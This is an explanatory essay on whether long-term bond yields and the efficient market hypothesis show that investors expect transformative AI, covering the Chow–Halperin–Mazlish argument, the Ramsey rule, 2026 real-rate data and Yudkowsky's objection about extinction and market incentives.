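# Market pricing of transformative AI risk and the limits of market efficiency for one-off events

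## How markets turn beliefs into prices

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes human life at least as much as the industrial revolution did, through explosive economic growth, human extinction or both. Since early 2023, economists have argued over whether bond prices show how likely investors think it is. A bond is a promise of money later, and what people will pay for it depends on what they expect to happen in the meantime. Someone who expects to be dead or vastly richer in twenty years has little reason to save for then. If enough investors thought that way, borrowers would have to offer high interest rates to attract lenders.

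Some people who build and fund AI expect it to bring either untold prosperity or human extinction, and soon. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, described this view among his friends in San Francisco in a Mercatus Center podcast interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He said people there are moving tens of billions of dollars based on such beliefs. On 31 March 2026, the day of the recording, the 30-year real interest rate (the rate after subtracting expected inflation) was 2.75%. Halperin called that the highest in 20 or 25 years, but within historical norms.

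Rates climbed further over the summer. A US auction of 30-year inflation-protected bonds in August ended at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years, as Enna reported in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). In late September the yield on ordinary 30-year Treasuries passed 5.61% for the first time since 2002, according to The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026). It peaked at 5.664% on 5 October and had fallen to 5.234% by 25 November, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). Long bonds are therefore cheap by the standards of the 2010s but ordinary by those of the 1990s, which is odd if an upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution is a few years off.

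*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines two extreme cases of transformative AI: aligned AI, which pursues goals matching human values and causes world output to grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI, which causes human extinction. World output usually grows by about 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years. At 30%, it would double in under three. The two definitions exclude outcomes between these extremes, such as growth of 8% a year or an AI takeover that left people alive but powerless. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses a looser definition with no threshold, which requires only that the technology have a large and lasting effect on living standards, particularly through consumption or existential risk.

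### Yields, real interest rates and TIPS

A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding the bond until the borrower repays it. A simplified bond that pays $1,000 in ten years and nothing before then yields 5.08% if it is bought for $609. The ordinary ten-year US government note had that yield on 3 December 2026, according to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026). If weaker demand lowers the simplified bond's price to $554, its yield rises to 6.08%, because the buyer pays less for the same $1,000. Price and yield always move in opposite directions. With long bonds, a small change in yield makes a noticeable change in price. On 25 November, the 30-year yield fell by 0.058 percentage points, and Dow Jones recorded a price rise of almost 0.9%.

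The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Someone who lends $100 at 5.08% gets back $105.08 a year later. If prices rise 2% over that year, the money buys about 3% more than the original $100 did. If prices rise 4.1%, the US inflation rate in October 2026, it buys less than 1% more. Since nobody knows future inflation when making the loan, the real rate on an ordinary bond is an estimate.

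Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, remove most of the guesswork from measuring real interest rates. According to TreasuryDirect, the US Treasury's website for savers, they are US government bonds whose principal (the sum the government owes) follows the Consumer Price Index. Between January and October 2026, the index rose from 325.252 to 337.511. Ignoring the short lag with which the Treasury applies the index, that raises a principal of $1,000 to $1,037.69 and a half-yearly interest payment of $10.00 to $10.38. Because the payments keep pace with prices, the yield on TIPS is already a real interest rate. On 3 December, the ten-year yield was 2.95%.

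Subtracting 2.95% from 5.08% leaves 2.13%, which Lange reads as the average inflation the market expects over the decade. This is close enough for most purposes, but Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in the blog post that preceded their paper, warn that TIPS yields also include compensation for risk and for the difficulty of selling the bonds quickly. The published yields are also estimates. Under the method described in the U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026), officials fit a curve to dealers' price quotations and read the yields off it. These complications matter little for a movement of several percentage points, but more for a movement of a tenth of a point.

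### The stochastic discount factor

A yield measures how much less buyers will pay for money later than for money now, but not why. Economists explain the difference with the stochastic discount factor, which is the value today of one extra unit of consumption in a given future state of the world, divided by that state's probability. The factor is low in states where people will be rich, because an extra dollar adds little to their lives, and high in states where they will be poor.

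Suppose next year brings either a boom or a slump, each with probability one half, and that the discount factor is 0.92 in the boom and 1.02 in the slump. A contract that pays $1 only in the boom costs 0.5 × 0.92, or 46 cents, and one that pays $1 only in the slump costs 51 cents. A safe bond pays $1 in both cases, so it costs 97 cents and yields about 3.1%. If investors come to expect a far bigger boom, in which an extra dollar is worth less and the discount factor is only 0.70, the bond's price falls to 86 cents and its yield rises to about 16%, even though its payment is as safe as before.

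Andrews and Farboodi write the general rule as

price today = E[M × Y],

where Y is the payoff, M is the stochastic discount factor and E is the average over all future states, weighted by probability. For a safe bond Y is always 1, so the price is simply the average of M. That is why they and others study government bonds when they want to know about AI, even though government bonds have nothing to do with AI. When the price of a safe bond moves, M has moved.

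Shares are harder to interpret because AI could change their payments as well as the discount rate. A share that pays $5 a year for ever is worth $100 when investors discount at 5%. If AI doubles both the payment and the discount rate, the share is still worth $100, so its price reveals neither change. In an appendix to their post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish add that AI companies' shares are worth something only if the technology turns out well, so a high price cannot signal a risk of extinction. They conclude that extracting AI forecasts from share prices is futile, which seems too strong. As one reader replied under the appendix, the price of chipmakers' shares relative to other companies' may still carry information about expected growth, whatever happens to share prices as a whole.

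### Efficient markets and the marginal trader

The usual starting point for judging whether the beliefs behind prices are any good is the efficient market hypothesis. It claims that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by using it. The economist Eugene Fama set out three versions in 1970, which differ in what counts as available. In the weak form, it is the record of past prices, so studying price charts doesn't help investors beat the market. The semi-strong form adds all public information, such as company accounts, news and published research. The strong form adds private information, so even an employee who had seen an unreleased AI model could not profit from knowing about it.

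Chow and colleagues defend roughly the semi-strong form, although one of their examples goes further. They write that after the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, the share price of lithium producers rose 461% while the share prices of producers of other radioactive metals did not change, even though the government had released nothing about lithium's role. The economist Armen Alchian worked out the bomb's ingredient from the share prices, and his superiors at the RAND Corporation suppressed his paper. The case is striking, but people remember it because the market turned out to be right.

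Prices can be wrong in an efficient market. Chow and colleagues say that the current price is almost certainly wrong but is still the best available guess, so nobody knows whether it should be higher or lower.

Trading for profit pushes the price towards the best guess. Imagine a contract that pays $1 if a certain bank fails, on sale at 40 cents. A trader with better information puts the chance of failure at 60%, so she expects to make 20 cents on the first contract she buys. Her buying uses up the lower-priced offers and raises the price until it reaches 60 cents, when she stops. The price now reflects her information, although she has told nobody. At each step she is the marginal trader, the one whose buying or selling moves the price at its current level. Most holders of an asset may have no opinion on the matter. The price depends on how much money the informed traders are willing and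 able to commit, which is why Chow and colleagues describe asset prices, crudely, as an average of investors' views weighted by wealth.

Now suppose that the firm behind the contract would probably collapse along with the bank, and would pay only half the time. The contract is then worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 cents, to the same trader. Her belief hasn't changed, but she now sells at 40 cents instead of buying, and drives the price down to 30. Anyone who read the price as a probability would conclude that she gave the bank a 30% chance of failing, when she actually gives it 60%. If the firm would never pay after a failure, the contract would be worth nothing to her, however certain she was that the bank would fail. A trader puts her information into a price only to the extent that she expects to collect, either when the event happens or earlier, by selling to someone who has come to share her view.

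### Testing the price and the model together

Showing that a market has mispriced something requires a model of what the price should have been. Any test of market efficiency therefore also tests the model, and a failed test could mean that the market is inefficient or that the model is wrong. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, which Chow and colleagues attribute to Fama's 1970 work.

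The bond market of 2026 is a current example. *Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026) showed that the rise in ten-year rates since late February had come mostly from real rates. That fits poorly with The Straits Times's account, which attributed the September sell-off partly to worry about inflation. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson 2026) pointed to supply, as AI companies and governments were selling more bonds and had to pay more to find buyers. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank suggested instead that investors were anticipating a productivity boom from AI (Yasmin 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually* (Klein 2026) argued that traders were growing confident that decades of weak growth had ended, and that rates were still low given that American incomes were rising about 7% a year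 in dollar terms.

Each explanation assumes a model of what the yield should be. If Klein is right, bond buyers had been too gloomy and were only now catching up, but if the supply explanation is right, the same yields could have been correct throughout. Similarly, when someone calculates that real rates should be 6% or more if transformative AI is near, and finds them at 3%, AI may not be near, investors may have missed it, or the calculation may be wrong. Researchers can sort out such possibilities for recurring events, such as company earnings, by studying thousands of cases, but transformative AI will arrive at most once.

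### Reading a probability from a prediction market

Prediction markets seem to avoid the need for a model. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. Someone who buys at 30 cents breaks even on average if the event has a 30% chance, so people read that price as a 30% probability.

A contract's price only approximates the probability of the event it covers. If a boom and a slump are equally likely, and everyone knows it, a contract that pays $1 in a boom might still cost 46 cents, and one that pays $1 in a slump 51 cents. Interest lowers both prices. Dividing them by 97 cents, the price of a safe bond that pays $1 either way, corrects for this and gives 47% for the boom and 53% for the slump. The remaining difference from 50% is the price of risk, which arises because people pay extra for money that arrives when they are poor.

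Waiting time distorts prices more when the event is far off. At a yield of 5.08%, $1 in ten years is worth 61 cents today. If stakes earn no interest and a contract pays out at the end of the decade, a trader who is certain that the event will happen by then has no reason to pay more than 61 cents. A trader who is certain that it won't happen can bet against it by paying $1 minus the contract's price. This beats a government bond only if the price is above 39 cents, so she has no reason to push the price below that. Read as probabilities, both prices would suggest a good deal of doubt. Exchanges that pay interest on stakes reduce this distortion. Fees also distort prices. With a charge of 2 cents per contract, a trader who puts the chance at 50% buys only below 48 cents and sells only above 52.

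Forecasting websites such as Metaculus avoid these distortions by asking people for probabilities directly, with no money at stake. But as Chow and colleagues point out, the argument for market efficiency then no longer applies, since nobody profits from correcting a bad forecast.

### Belief, price and profit

Arguments about AI and interest rates often confuse what traders believe, what can be inferred about those beliefs from prices, and whether anyone can profit from a wrong price. A pension manager may sincerely believe there is a 10% chance of human extinction by 2050 and still buy 30-year bonds, because she owes pensions in the other 90% of cases. Her trades would show almost nothing of that belief. Prices can also be uninformative about changes that are large but not extreme. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin said that growth of 5% a year would be astounding for the United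 States but hard to detect from interest rates.

Strictly, the efficient market hypothesis is about profit. People who cite it as evidence that AI is far off are drawing a conclusion about belief, which follows only if a trader who knew better could have made money by trading on that knowledge. Economists use the term "limits of arbitrage" for the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting a price. Chow and colleagues argue that when real rates are low, either transformative AI is unlikely for decades or investors who expect it sooner can profit by betting that rates will rise. They allow for an exception in which an unaligned AI kills everyone overnight, before the market can correct, so that nobody could have profited from knowing the price was wrong.

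## The case that low interest rates show markets do not expect transformative AI soon

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published their argument in January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, in a blog post called *AGI and the EMH* (artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis). They reasoned that if investors expected transformative AI within a few decades, long-term real interest rates would be very high, whether investors expected AI to make them rich or to kill them. Rates were low. The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%, and the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4% in the autumn of 2021. The three concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or bond buyers were making an enormous mistake.

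Part of the argument's appeal is that it requires no knowledge of AI. Most forecasts at the time came from surveys of machine-learning researchers or from estimates of when computers would match the human brain's processing power. Basil Halperin, in his episode of the podcast *Justified Posteriors*, presented bond prices as an indirect alternative that draws on knowledge scattered across the economy. He and his co-authors expanded the post into a paper in November 2023 and have since retitled it *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) cites the 2026 version for the same central claim.

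### Why abundance and extinction both raise rates

A person can spend a dollar this year or lend it for a year at the real rate r. Lending brings back 1 + r dollars, but she values each of them less than a dollar today, for up to three reasons. She may be impatient, which lowers the value of next year's dollar by a fraction ρ. There is a chance δ that she will be dead. And if her consumption grows at a rate g, she will be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to her. How much less depends on her risk aversion, γ. Doubling her consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

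She is indifferent between spending and lending when the two are worth the same:

1 = (1 + r) × (1 − ρ) × (1 − δ) × (1 + g)^(−γ).

If the rates are small, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg.

The real interest rate equals time preference, plus the annual risk of death, plus risk aversion times growth. Economists call this the Ramsey rule, although they usually include the risk of death in time preference. The original post writes γ as σ, while the paper uses σ for 1/γ.

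With impatience of 1% a year, γ equal to 1 and no risk of death, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The real rates that Chow and colleagues collected never exceeded 5%.

Their example for extinction is a person who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and who otherwise expects the same income as now. If she borrows $10 at a real interest rate of zero, she expects to repay only $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to repay. The loan stops being a bargain only when the rate reaches 100%, so that she owes $20 if humanity survives.

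If most people want to spend more and save less, borrowers compete for a smaller pool of savings, and the interest rate rises until enough people are willing to lend. People who expect to die contribute to this rise by spending their money, without having to win a bet on extinction. The mechanism therefore seems to escape the objection, associated with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that nobody is paid for foreseeing the end of the world.

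The derivation treats everyone as alike and holds the path of consumption fixed. Chow and colleagues found the same relationship in models where people cannot borrow freely and in models where generations overlap. They also identified cases in which growth would not raise rates. If people cared only about how their consumption compared with their neighbours', an extra dollar would be as valuable as before when everyone grew rich together. New products could have the same effect by giving people new reasons to want money. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases. A growth boom that made the future more uncertain could lower rates, because people save more when they are worried. In a model by Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), safe rates fall to near zero while growth rises to 11%.

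A common objection is that if only a small group in Silicon Valley expects to become very rich, everyone else has as much reason to save as ever. Chow and colleagues reply that people influence interest rates roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the saving of the very rich would dominate, and that growth of 30% a year could hardly happen without benefiting most of the economy. The first point is stronger than the second, because output can grow quickly while most people's share of it shrinks, and people who expect to lose their jobs to AI might save more in the meantime.

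### Why they use bonds instead of shares

Abundance and extinction push a safe bond's yield in the same direction. They pull share prices in different directions, and even the effect of abundance alone is unclear. A share whose dividends grow for ever at the rate g is worth this year's dividend divided by r − g. Substituting the Ramsey rule for r gives

r − g = ρ + δ + (γ − 1)g.

If γ is 1, growth drops out, and faster growth leaves the price unchanged relative to the dividend. If γ is 2 and impatience is 1%, raising growth from 2% to 5% raises r − g from 3% to 6%, and the share falls from 33 times its dividend to 17 times. If γ is below 1, the share rises. Economists don't agree on which side of 1 the true value lies. (The 2023 draft states the condition the wrong way round in one sentence, though the example that follows has it right.)

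Chow and colleagues give other reasons to avoid using share prices to infer what markets expect. The company that builds transformative AI might not be allowed to keep the profits. OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time, and a government might nationalise the technology. The company might also be unlisted, so no share index would include it. Land and raw materials could become extremely valuable if AI replaced workers but still needed space and copper, but their prices also depend on interest rates and on whether humans survive to own them.

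A bond's fixed payment removes most of these complications, but it also makes the two outcomes indistinguishable. In the simulation that accompanied the 2023 post, Chow and colleagues varied the chance that transformative AI would be unaligned from zero to 100%, and the 30-year real rate moved only from 5.8% to 6.3%. High real rates could therefore mean that investors expect either great prosperity or extinction, and other evidence would be needed to tell which.

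### How much a given chance adds to a yield

Investors might well hold milder beliefs than expecting growth of 30% or an even chance of extinction within a year. A bond that pays $1,000 after inflation in thirty years, and nothing before then, costs $472 at a real yield of 2.5%, compounded continuously. Suppose buyers come to see a 10% chance that, before the bond matures, AI will either kill everyone or make people so rich that another $1,000 means nothing to them. The payment is worthless in those futures and worth the same as before in the rest, so the bond's price falls by 10% to $425 and its yield rises to 2.85%.

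In general, a chance p of such an event by year T multiplies the price by 1 − p. Spread over the life of the bond, that adds

−ln(1 − p) / T

to the annual yield. It is the most that a chance p can add if the other futures stay as they were, because a payment cannot be worth less than nothing. A boom that left extra money with some value would add less.

| Chance of extinction or explosive abundance before the bond matures | Most it can add to a 10-year yield (percentage points) | Most it can add to a 30-year yield (percentage points) |
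|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2.23 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.93 | 2.31 |
| 90% | 23.03 | 7.68 |

The ten-year yield reacts three times as strongly because the same loss of value is spread over a third of the time, but it reflects only what might happen within ten years. If buyers place the whole 10% chance in the first decade, the ten-year yield rises by 1.05 percentage points and the 30-year yield by 0.35. If they spread the risk evenly over thirty years, both rise by 0.35. If they expect nothing until after the first decade, the ten-year yield doesn't change. In principle, comparing maturities can therefore show both when investors expect the event and how likely they think it is.

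The simulation by Chow and colleagues fits this formula closely. They took their probabilities from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra: a 2% chance of transformative AI each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. These compound to about 64% over thirty years, which under the formula would raise the 30-year real rate by at most 3.4 percentage points. They assumed that AI would cause extinction in 15% of cases and growth of 30% a year in the rest. The simulated rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. This increase of 3.1 points is slightly below the limit because an aligned AI that arrives late in the period, such as in 2050, has little time to raise incomes by 2052.

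With a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027, they simulated a 30-year rate that was 13 points higher. This is well above the 2.3 points in the table because they assumed that the same yearly risk would continue after 2027, which brings the chance to about 98% over thirty years. An investor who thought there was a 50% chance in the first five years and no chance afterwards would want only 2.3 points more on a 30-year bond.

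A small chance of extinction is hard to detect in long-term bond yields. A 10% chance within thirty years adds at most 0.35 points to the 30-year yield. The ordinary 30-year Treasury yield fell by slightly more than that in the seven weeks after its October peak, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Nobody knows to within a third of a point what the 30-year rate would be without AI, so the rate cannot show whether investors put the chance at 2% or at 10%. A large chance in the near future would be easier to detect. If investors saw a 50% chance within ten years, the ten-year real yield would be almost 7 points higher, and ordinary economic forces could not easily hide that.

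### Have real rates followed expected growth?

This argument assumes that investors behave roughly as the Ramsey rule describes. Older studies found only a weak connection between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues think poor measurement explains this, since researchers usually estimated expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, for example, US inflation was 3.7% but falling fast, and professional forecasters expected only 2.7% over the following year. Using past inflation would have understated the real rate by one percentage point.

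They addressed this by using inflation-linked bonds such as TIPS. The data start in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States. They compared the yield at the end of each year with economic growth over the following 10 years, and for Britain and the United States also over 15 and 20 years. Faster growth tended to follow higher yields. On the line they fitted to the ten-year data, the American real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 corresponds to growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and the British yield of −0.2% corresponds to growth of 0.7%. They said that using the line this way takes it "far too seriously", but both figures are far below 30%.

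The charts are weaker evidence than they look. Real yields and growth both change slowly (a property called serial correlation), and two series that drift downwards together will appear related even if neither affects the other. The overlapping periods add to the problem, because growth from 2000 to 2010 and growth from 2001 to 2011 have nine years in common. Up to 2022, the four countries provide only about ten separate decades in total, and their economies tend to boom and slump at the same time. Ageing populations may also have lowered rates for reasons unrelated to expected growth. Chow and colleagues acknowledge all of this and ran no formal tests on the charts. They also found a similar pattern in 39 countries since 1954 between yields on ordinary bonds and later growth, neither adjusted for inflation. They reasonably give this result less weight, since inflation raises both numbers.

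Chow and colleagues ran a better test using surveys from Consensus Economics, which regularly asks professional forecasters what growth and inflation they expect over the next ten years. The data covered 89 countries over about thirty years. Where no inflation-linked bonds existed, they estimated the real rate by subtracting forecast inflation from the ordinary ten-year yield. Where possible, they also subtracted an allowance for the risk of government default, based on the price of insurance against it. They then tested whether real rates rose when forecasters became more optimistic about growth. Using changes instead of levels partly answers the serial correlation objection, because a slow drift shared by both series then affects the result much less.

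Real interest rates rose with expected growth, by between 0.2 and 1 point for each one-point increase, and the average estimate was 0.53. This coefficient corresponds to γ in the Ramsey rule. If the relationship held far outside the range of the data, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to real rates at the average estimate and more than 5 at the lowest.

It is hard to know whether the relationship would hold. The authors left out cases in which the ten-year growth forecast changed by more than half a point between surveys, because they thought their measures were unreliable in turbulent times. They report that including those cases did not change the direction of the results. Even so, a relationship estimated from changes of less than half a point is being extrapolated to a change of 28 points. Expected growth also explained only 1% to 10% of the variation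 in rate changes. It might still dominate if the changes in it were fifty times larger, as Chow and colleagues suppose, but the data don't test this.

The survey results also can't show whether expected growth causes higher interest rates. When businesses see good opportunities, they borrow to build factories, which raises both interest rates and growth. Growth forecasts and rates would then move together even if no household saved less because it expected to be rich. Chow and colleagues planned to use patents to test for causation. New patents sometimes surprise investors with good news about technology, and these surprises should be largely independent of other influences on interest rates. If real rates rose after them, expected growth would be the likely reason. In the November 2023 draft, they say that rates did rise, but the section on patents gives no figures and ends with the words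 "In progress".

In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin accepted that demand for capital also raises rates, and said that borrowing by AI companies was probably doing so already, mentioning a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. This does little to weaken his conclusion from low rates. If investors expected explosive growth, companies would borrow more and households would save less, so low rates would be even more surprising. But high rates become harder to interpret, because a company may borrow to build data centres when it expects good profits over the next five years, without believing that the whole economy is about to grow at 30%.

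### Do people save less when they expect to die?

Nobody has observed interest rates before an extinction, so Chow and colleagues turned to indirect evidence from studies of people who learned something about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment became available near them. In a separate experiment there, people who had been too pessimistic about their survival invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them how long they could expect to live. In the United States, people who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell sharply after 1946, and each additional year of life expectancy was associated with 3% more schooling.

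These studies support the first step of the argument, that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but not the second, that interest rates rise as a result. A few thousand Malawian farmers are too few to affect a national interest rate, and much of the investment was in schooling, which isn't traded in financial markets. The studies probably understate how much the prospect of extinction would reduce investment, because a dying parent still has reason to save for her children, and extinction would remove that reason too.

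Surveys about nuclear war come closer, because a nuclear war would threaten everyone at once. People who thought nuclear war more likely saved less according to the 2023 post, but more according to the November 2023 draft. The draft's wording is probably a slip, since it cites the surveys as support for the theory and also reports that national saving was lower in countries where more people feared a war. That comparison between countries covered only 19 of them, and saving differs among rich countries for many other reasons.

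A further problem with the nuclear evidence is that many people would have survived the kind of war that threatened during the Cuban missile crisis, and they would have badly needed their savings. Chow and colleagues note that economists expect the risk of such disasters to lower real rates, because people save as a precaution. So whether fear of a catastrophe raises or lowers real rates depends on whether investors imagine that it would kill everyone or leave them alive and poor. Someone who feared both equally might not change how much she saves.

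### What the rates of 2026 rule out

Long-term real rates were low by any standard when the argument first appeared, but they no longer are. Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, put the 30-year TIPS yield at 3.02% on 20 August, and on 24 September Kotok put it at about 2.95%. It may have fallen since, because the yield on ordinary 30-year Treasuries was lower in late November than in late September. The ten-year real yield has stayed high, at 2.91% on 2 December according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) and 2.95% a day later according to Lange.

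Much of the rise came too early for AI to be an obvious cause. Christensen and Rudebusch used four daily estimates, based on TIPS prices, of the natural rate of interest, which is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. They added up how far each estimate moved in the three days around different kinds of news. Between their low points in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025, the estimates rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points, mostly before the end of 2023. Movements around 52 pieces of news about the government budget accounted for 0.23 points of that rise. The estimates fell around Federal Reserve meetings, and also around 26 releases of new AI models, by a total of 0.28 points for the AI releases.

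If each new model had made investors expect transformative AI sooner, the Ramsey rule would have predicted a rise in interest rates around the releases. Christensen and Rudebusch call the overall increase in rates a puzzle. Because rates rose in many countries at once, they suggest looking for worldwide causes, such as the fragmentation of trade and finance or the memory of high inflation. Their method would miss beliefs that spread gradually, through rumours and company earnings calls, and their data end before rates climbed in 2026.

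That climb was also mostly in real rates, as Chinn showed for ten-year bonds, and AI more plausibly contributed to it. Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh* reported in 2026 that large technology companies had issued more than $300 billion of bonds. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that this issuance had an effect similar to increasing the supply of long-term Treasuries by more than 10%. Much more borrowing may follow. Mike Dolan, a Reuters columnist, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment will reach $7.6 trillion over five years. The BIS, which serves the world's central banks, judges that AI's effects on demand are already large, but that the size and timing of its effects on productivity remain uncertain. In 2025, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, but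 only modestly. Rates could rise for any of these reasons even if nobody expected 30% growth or extinction.

Halperin's claims have narrowed as rates have risen. The 2023 post concluded that investors were not giving high odds to transformative AI even 30 to 50 years ahead. In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, he said that rates ruled out only the most extreme scenario on a short horizon. He thought investors did not foresee explosive growth in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next twenty, though he considered it quite possible in the long run. The narrower claim is sensible, because a 30-year bond's yield could never have shown whether investors saw a modest chance of transformative AI several decades away.

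He has also said that a further rise in real rates would make him reconsider. When he spoke to Justified Posteriors, the 30-year real rate was 2.6% and the ten-year rate 1.8%, and he said that a rise of another percentage point would leave him "pretty surprised and interested". The ten-year rate had risen by about 1.15 points by early December 2026, while the 30-year rate had risen by only about 0.35 points by September. The formula predicts a larger rise in the ten-year rate if investors have begun to take seriously an upheaval within the next decade, but the same pattern occurs when they expect the central bank to keep short-term rates high. With American inflation at 4.1% in October and the two-year Treasury yield at 4.86% in early December, expectations about the central bank are the more natural explanation.

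The same formula gives a rough limit on what investors could believe at these yields. The 10-year and 30-year real rates were both 1.6% at the end of 2022, and both are about 2.95% at the latest readings. If fear of extinction or hope of abundance explained the whole increase, investors would have raised their estimate of the annual chance of such an outcome by roughly 1.35 percentage points, which accumulates to 13% over ten years and 33% over thirty. A more extreme assumption is that real rates would be zero without AI, roughly where they were in early 2022. The entire yield would then compensate investors for the possibility that money will stop mattering, which implies a 26% chance within ten years and 59% within thirty.

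These limits would be higher if worry about the future were also holding rates down by making people save more. But this extra saving would have to lower the ten-year rate by about 4 percentage points for the rate to be consistent with a 50% chance by 2036. Investors who think transformative AI of this extreme kind is more likely than not within a decade therefore still disagree with the bond market, as they did in 2023. Those who put the chance at one in four can just about reconcile it with today's ten-year yield, whereas at the end of 2022 they would have had to assume a negative real rate in a world without AI.

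## The case that markets cannot signal extinction because nobody is paid for foreseeing it

Investors who think the bond market has misjudged inflation can bet against it and profit if the inflation figures prove them right. Yudkowsky, commenting under the 2023 post by Chow and colleagues, objected that nobody can profit this way from foreseeing extinction, and that bond yields therefore contain no forecast of it. His objection is about how knowledge gets into prices, so it applies as much to real yields near 3% as to the 1.6% yields when he made it.

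### Prices as forecasts of later agreement

A trader who foresees an event before others do buys or sells early because she expects the rest of the market to agree with her later, usually once the event has plainly happened. In Yudkowsky's account, she is really predicting that agreement. In his example, traders cannot run a market on whether potassium supplements make people lose weight, only on what a trial will report or what a named judge will declare in five years. The difference rarely matters, because facts usually persuade people eventually. It does matter for the claim that AI will have killed everyone by 2030, because in 2030 either people will be alive and agree that the claim was false, or nobody will be left to agree on anything. A trader who correctly foresees extinction can work out in advance that the other traders will never admit their mistake and pay her, so she has no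 reason to trade on what she knows.

He concludes that bond yields show only what most traders will believe a few years from now. Yields would be calm if AI were harmless, but also if it were about to kill everyone and most traders had not noticed.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, and a 98% chance that yields stay calm if extinction isn't coming. If she thinks traders would foresee extinction and push yields up 60% of the time, seeing calm yields should lower her estimate to 29%. If she agrees with Yudkowsky that traders would almost never act on it, and so expects calm yields 95% of the time even if extinction is coming, her estimate should fall only to 49%.

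### The personal idea and the market idea

Suppose that Omega, an infallible predictor from philosophical thought experiments, tells one person that everyone will be dead in 2030. Yudkowsky agrees that she need not save for retirement, but rejects the idea that she should bet on higher real interest rates and expect a profit. He calls these the personal idea and the market idea. Her knowledge alone is enough to justify the first, but she can profit from the bet only if other people also change what they do with their money, early enough for her to enjoy the winnings.

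He explains why they might not by imagining successive groups of bond traders. At first, one in a thousand knows the argument for a sudden AI takeover. Two years of alarming news raise this to about one in a hundred. Each newcomer reasons that if the warning is right she will be dead, and if it is wrong she will have made an embarrassing trade and lost her job. So she doesn't trade, and the earlier group, expecting this, doesn't trade either. Even in the final week, the best-informed traders take their holidays early and use their savings to spend time with their families, while bond prices don't change.

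For a trader in that last week, no probability of extinction makes the trade worthwhile, because she gains nothing if extinction happens and gets fired if it doesn't. Years earlier, the trade could still pay off, because rates might rise in time. Suppose a bet on higher rates costs $10 that she would otherwise have spent on herself, and returns $60 if rates jump while she can still use the money. To break even, she needs the chance of such a jump to be at least one in six. Her estimate of the probability of extinction matters only insofar as it changes what she expects other traders to do.

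The calculation changes if she would never have spent the $10. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), points out that a worried person who bets out of savings and then dies has given up no consumption. If she keeps saving despite her fears, the $10 is a real loss only if the world carries on and rates don't move. If she sees a 50% chance of extinction with no jump in rates beforehand, a one-in-twelve chance that rates jump in time is enough to justify the bet.

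The idea that markets can signal extinction also requires traders to guess correctly which way real interest rates will move. Yudkowsky was not sure that rates would rise even if everybody expected extinction, because lending and borrowing might both dry up. He cited Covid as a disaster that a trader could have known about early without knowing what real rates would do.

The Omega example makes his case look stronger than it is. Omega tells only one person, who cannot show the proof to anyone else. People who actually expect extinction rely on published research, security incidents and the behaviour of AI models. Others can inspect all of this evidence, so those who expect extinction have at least some reason to think that others will eventually agree.

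### A machine that pays out too late

Jakob (2023) made a more formal version of the argument in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 24 April 2023. He assumed for the sake of argument that transformative AI would either cause extinction or make everyone so rich that more money would hardly matter. He then asked what an investor who knew it was coming could do about it.

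He starts with an ordinary investment, which he pictures as a machine that takes in $1 and later pays out $100, plus fair compensation for the wait. Any patient investor who knows this will value the machine at $99 today, and competition between such investors will immediately push its price up to $99. An owner who wants her money sooner can sell to someone willing to wait.

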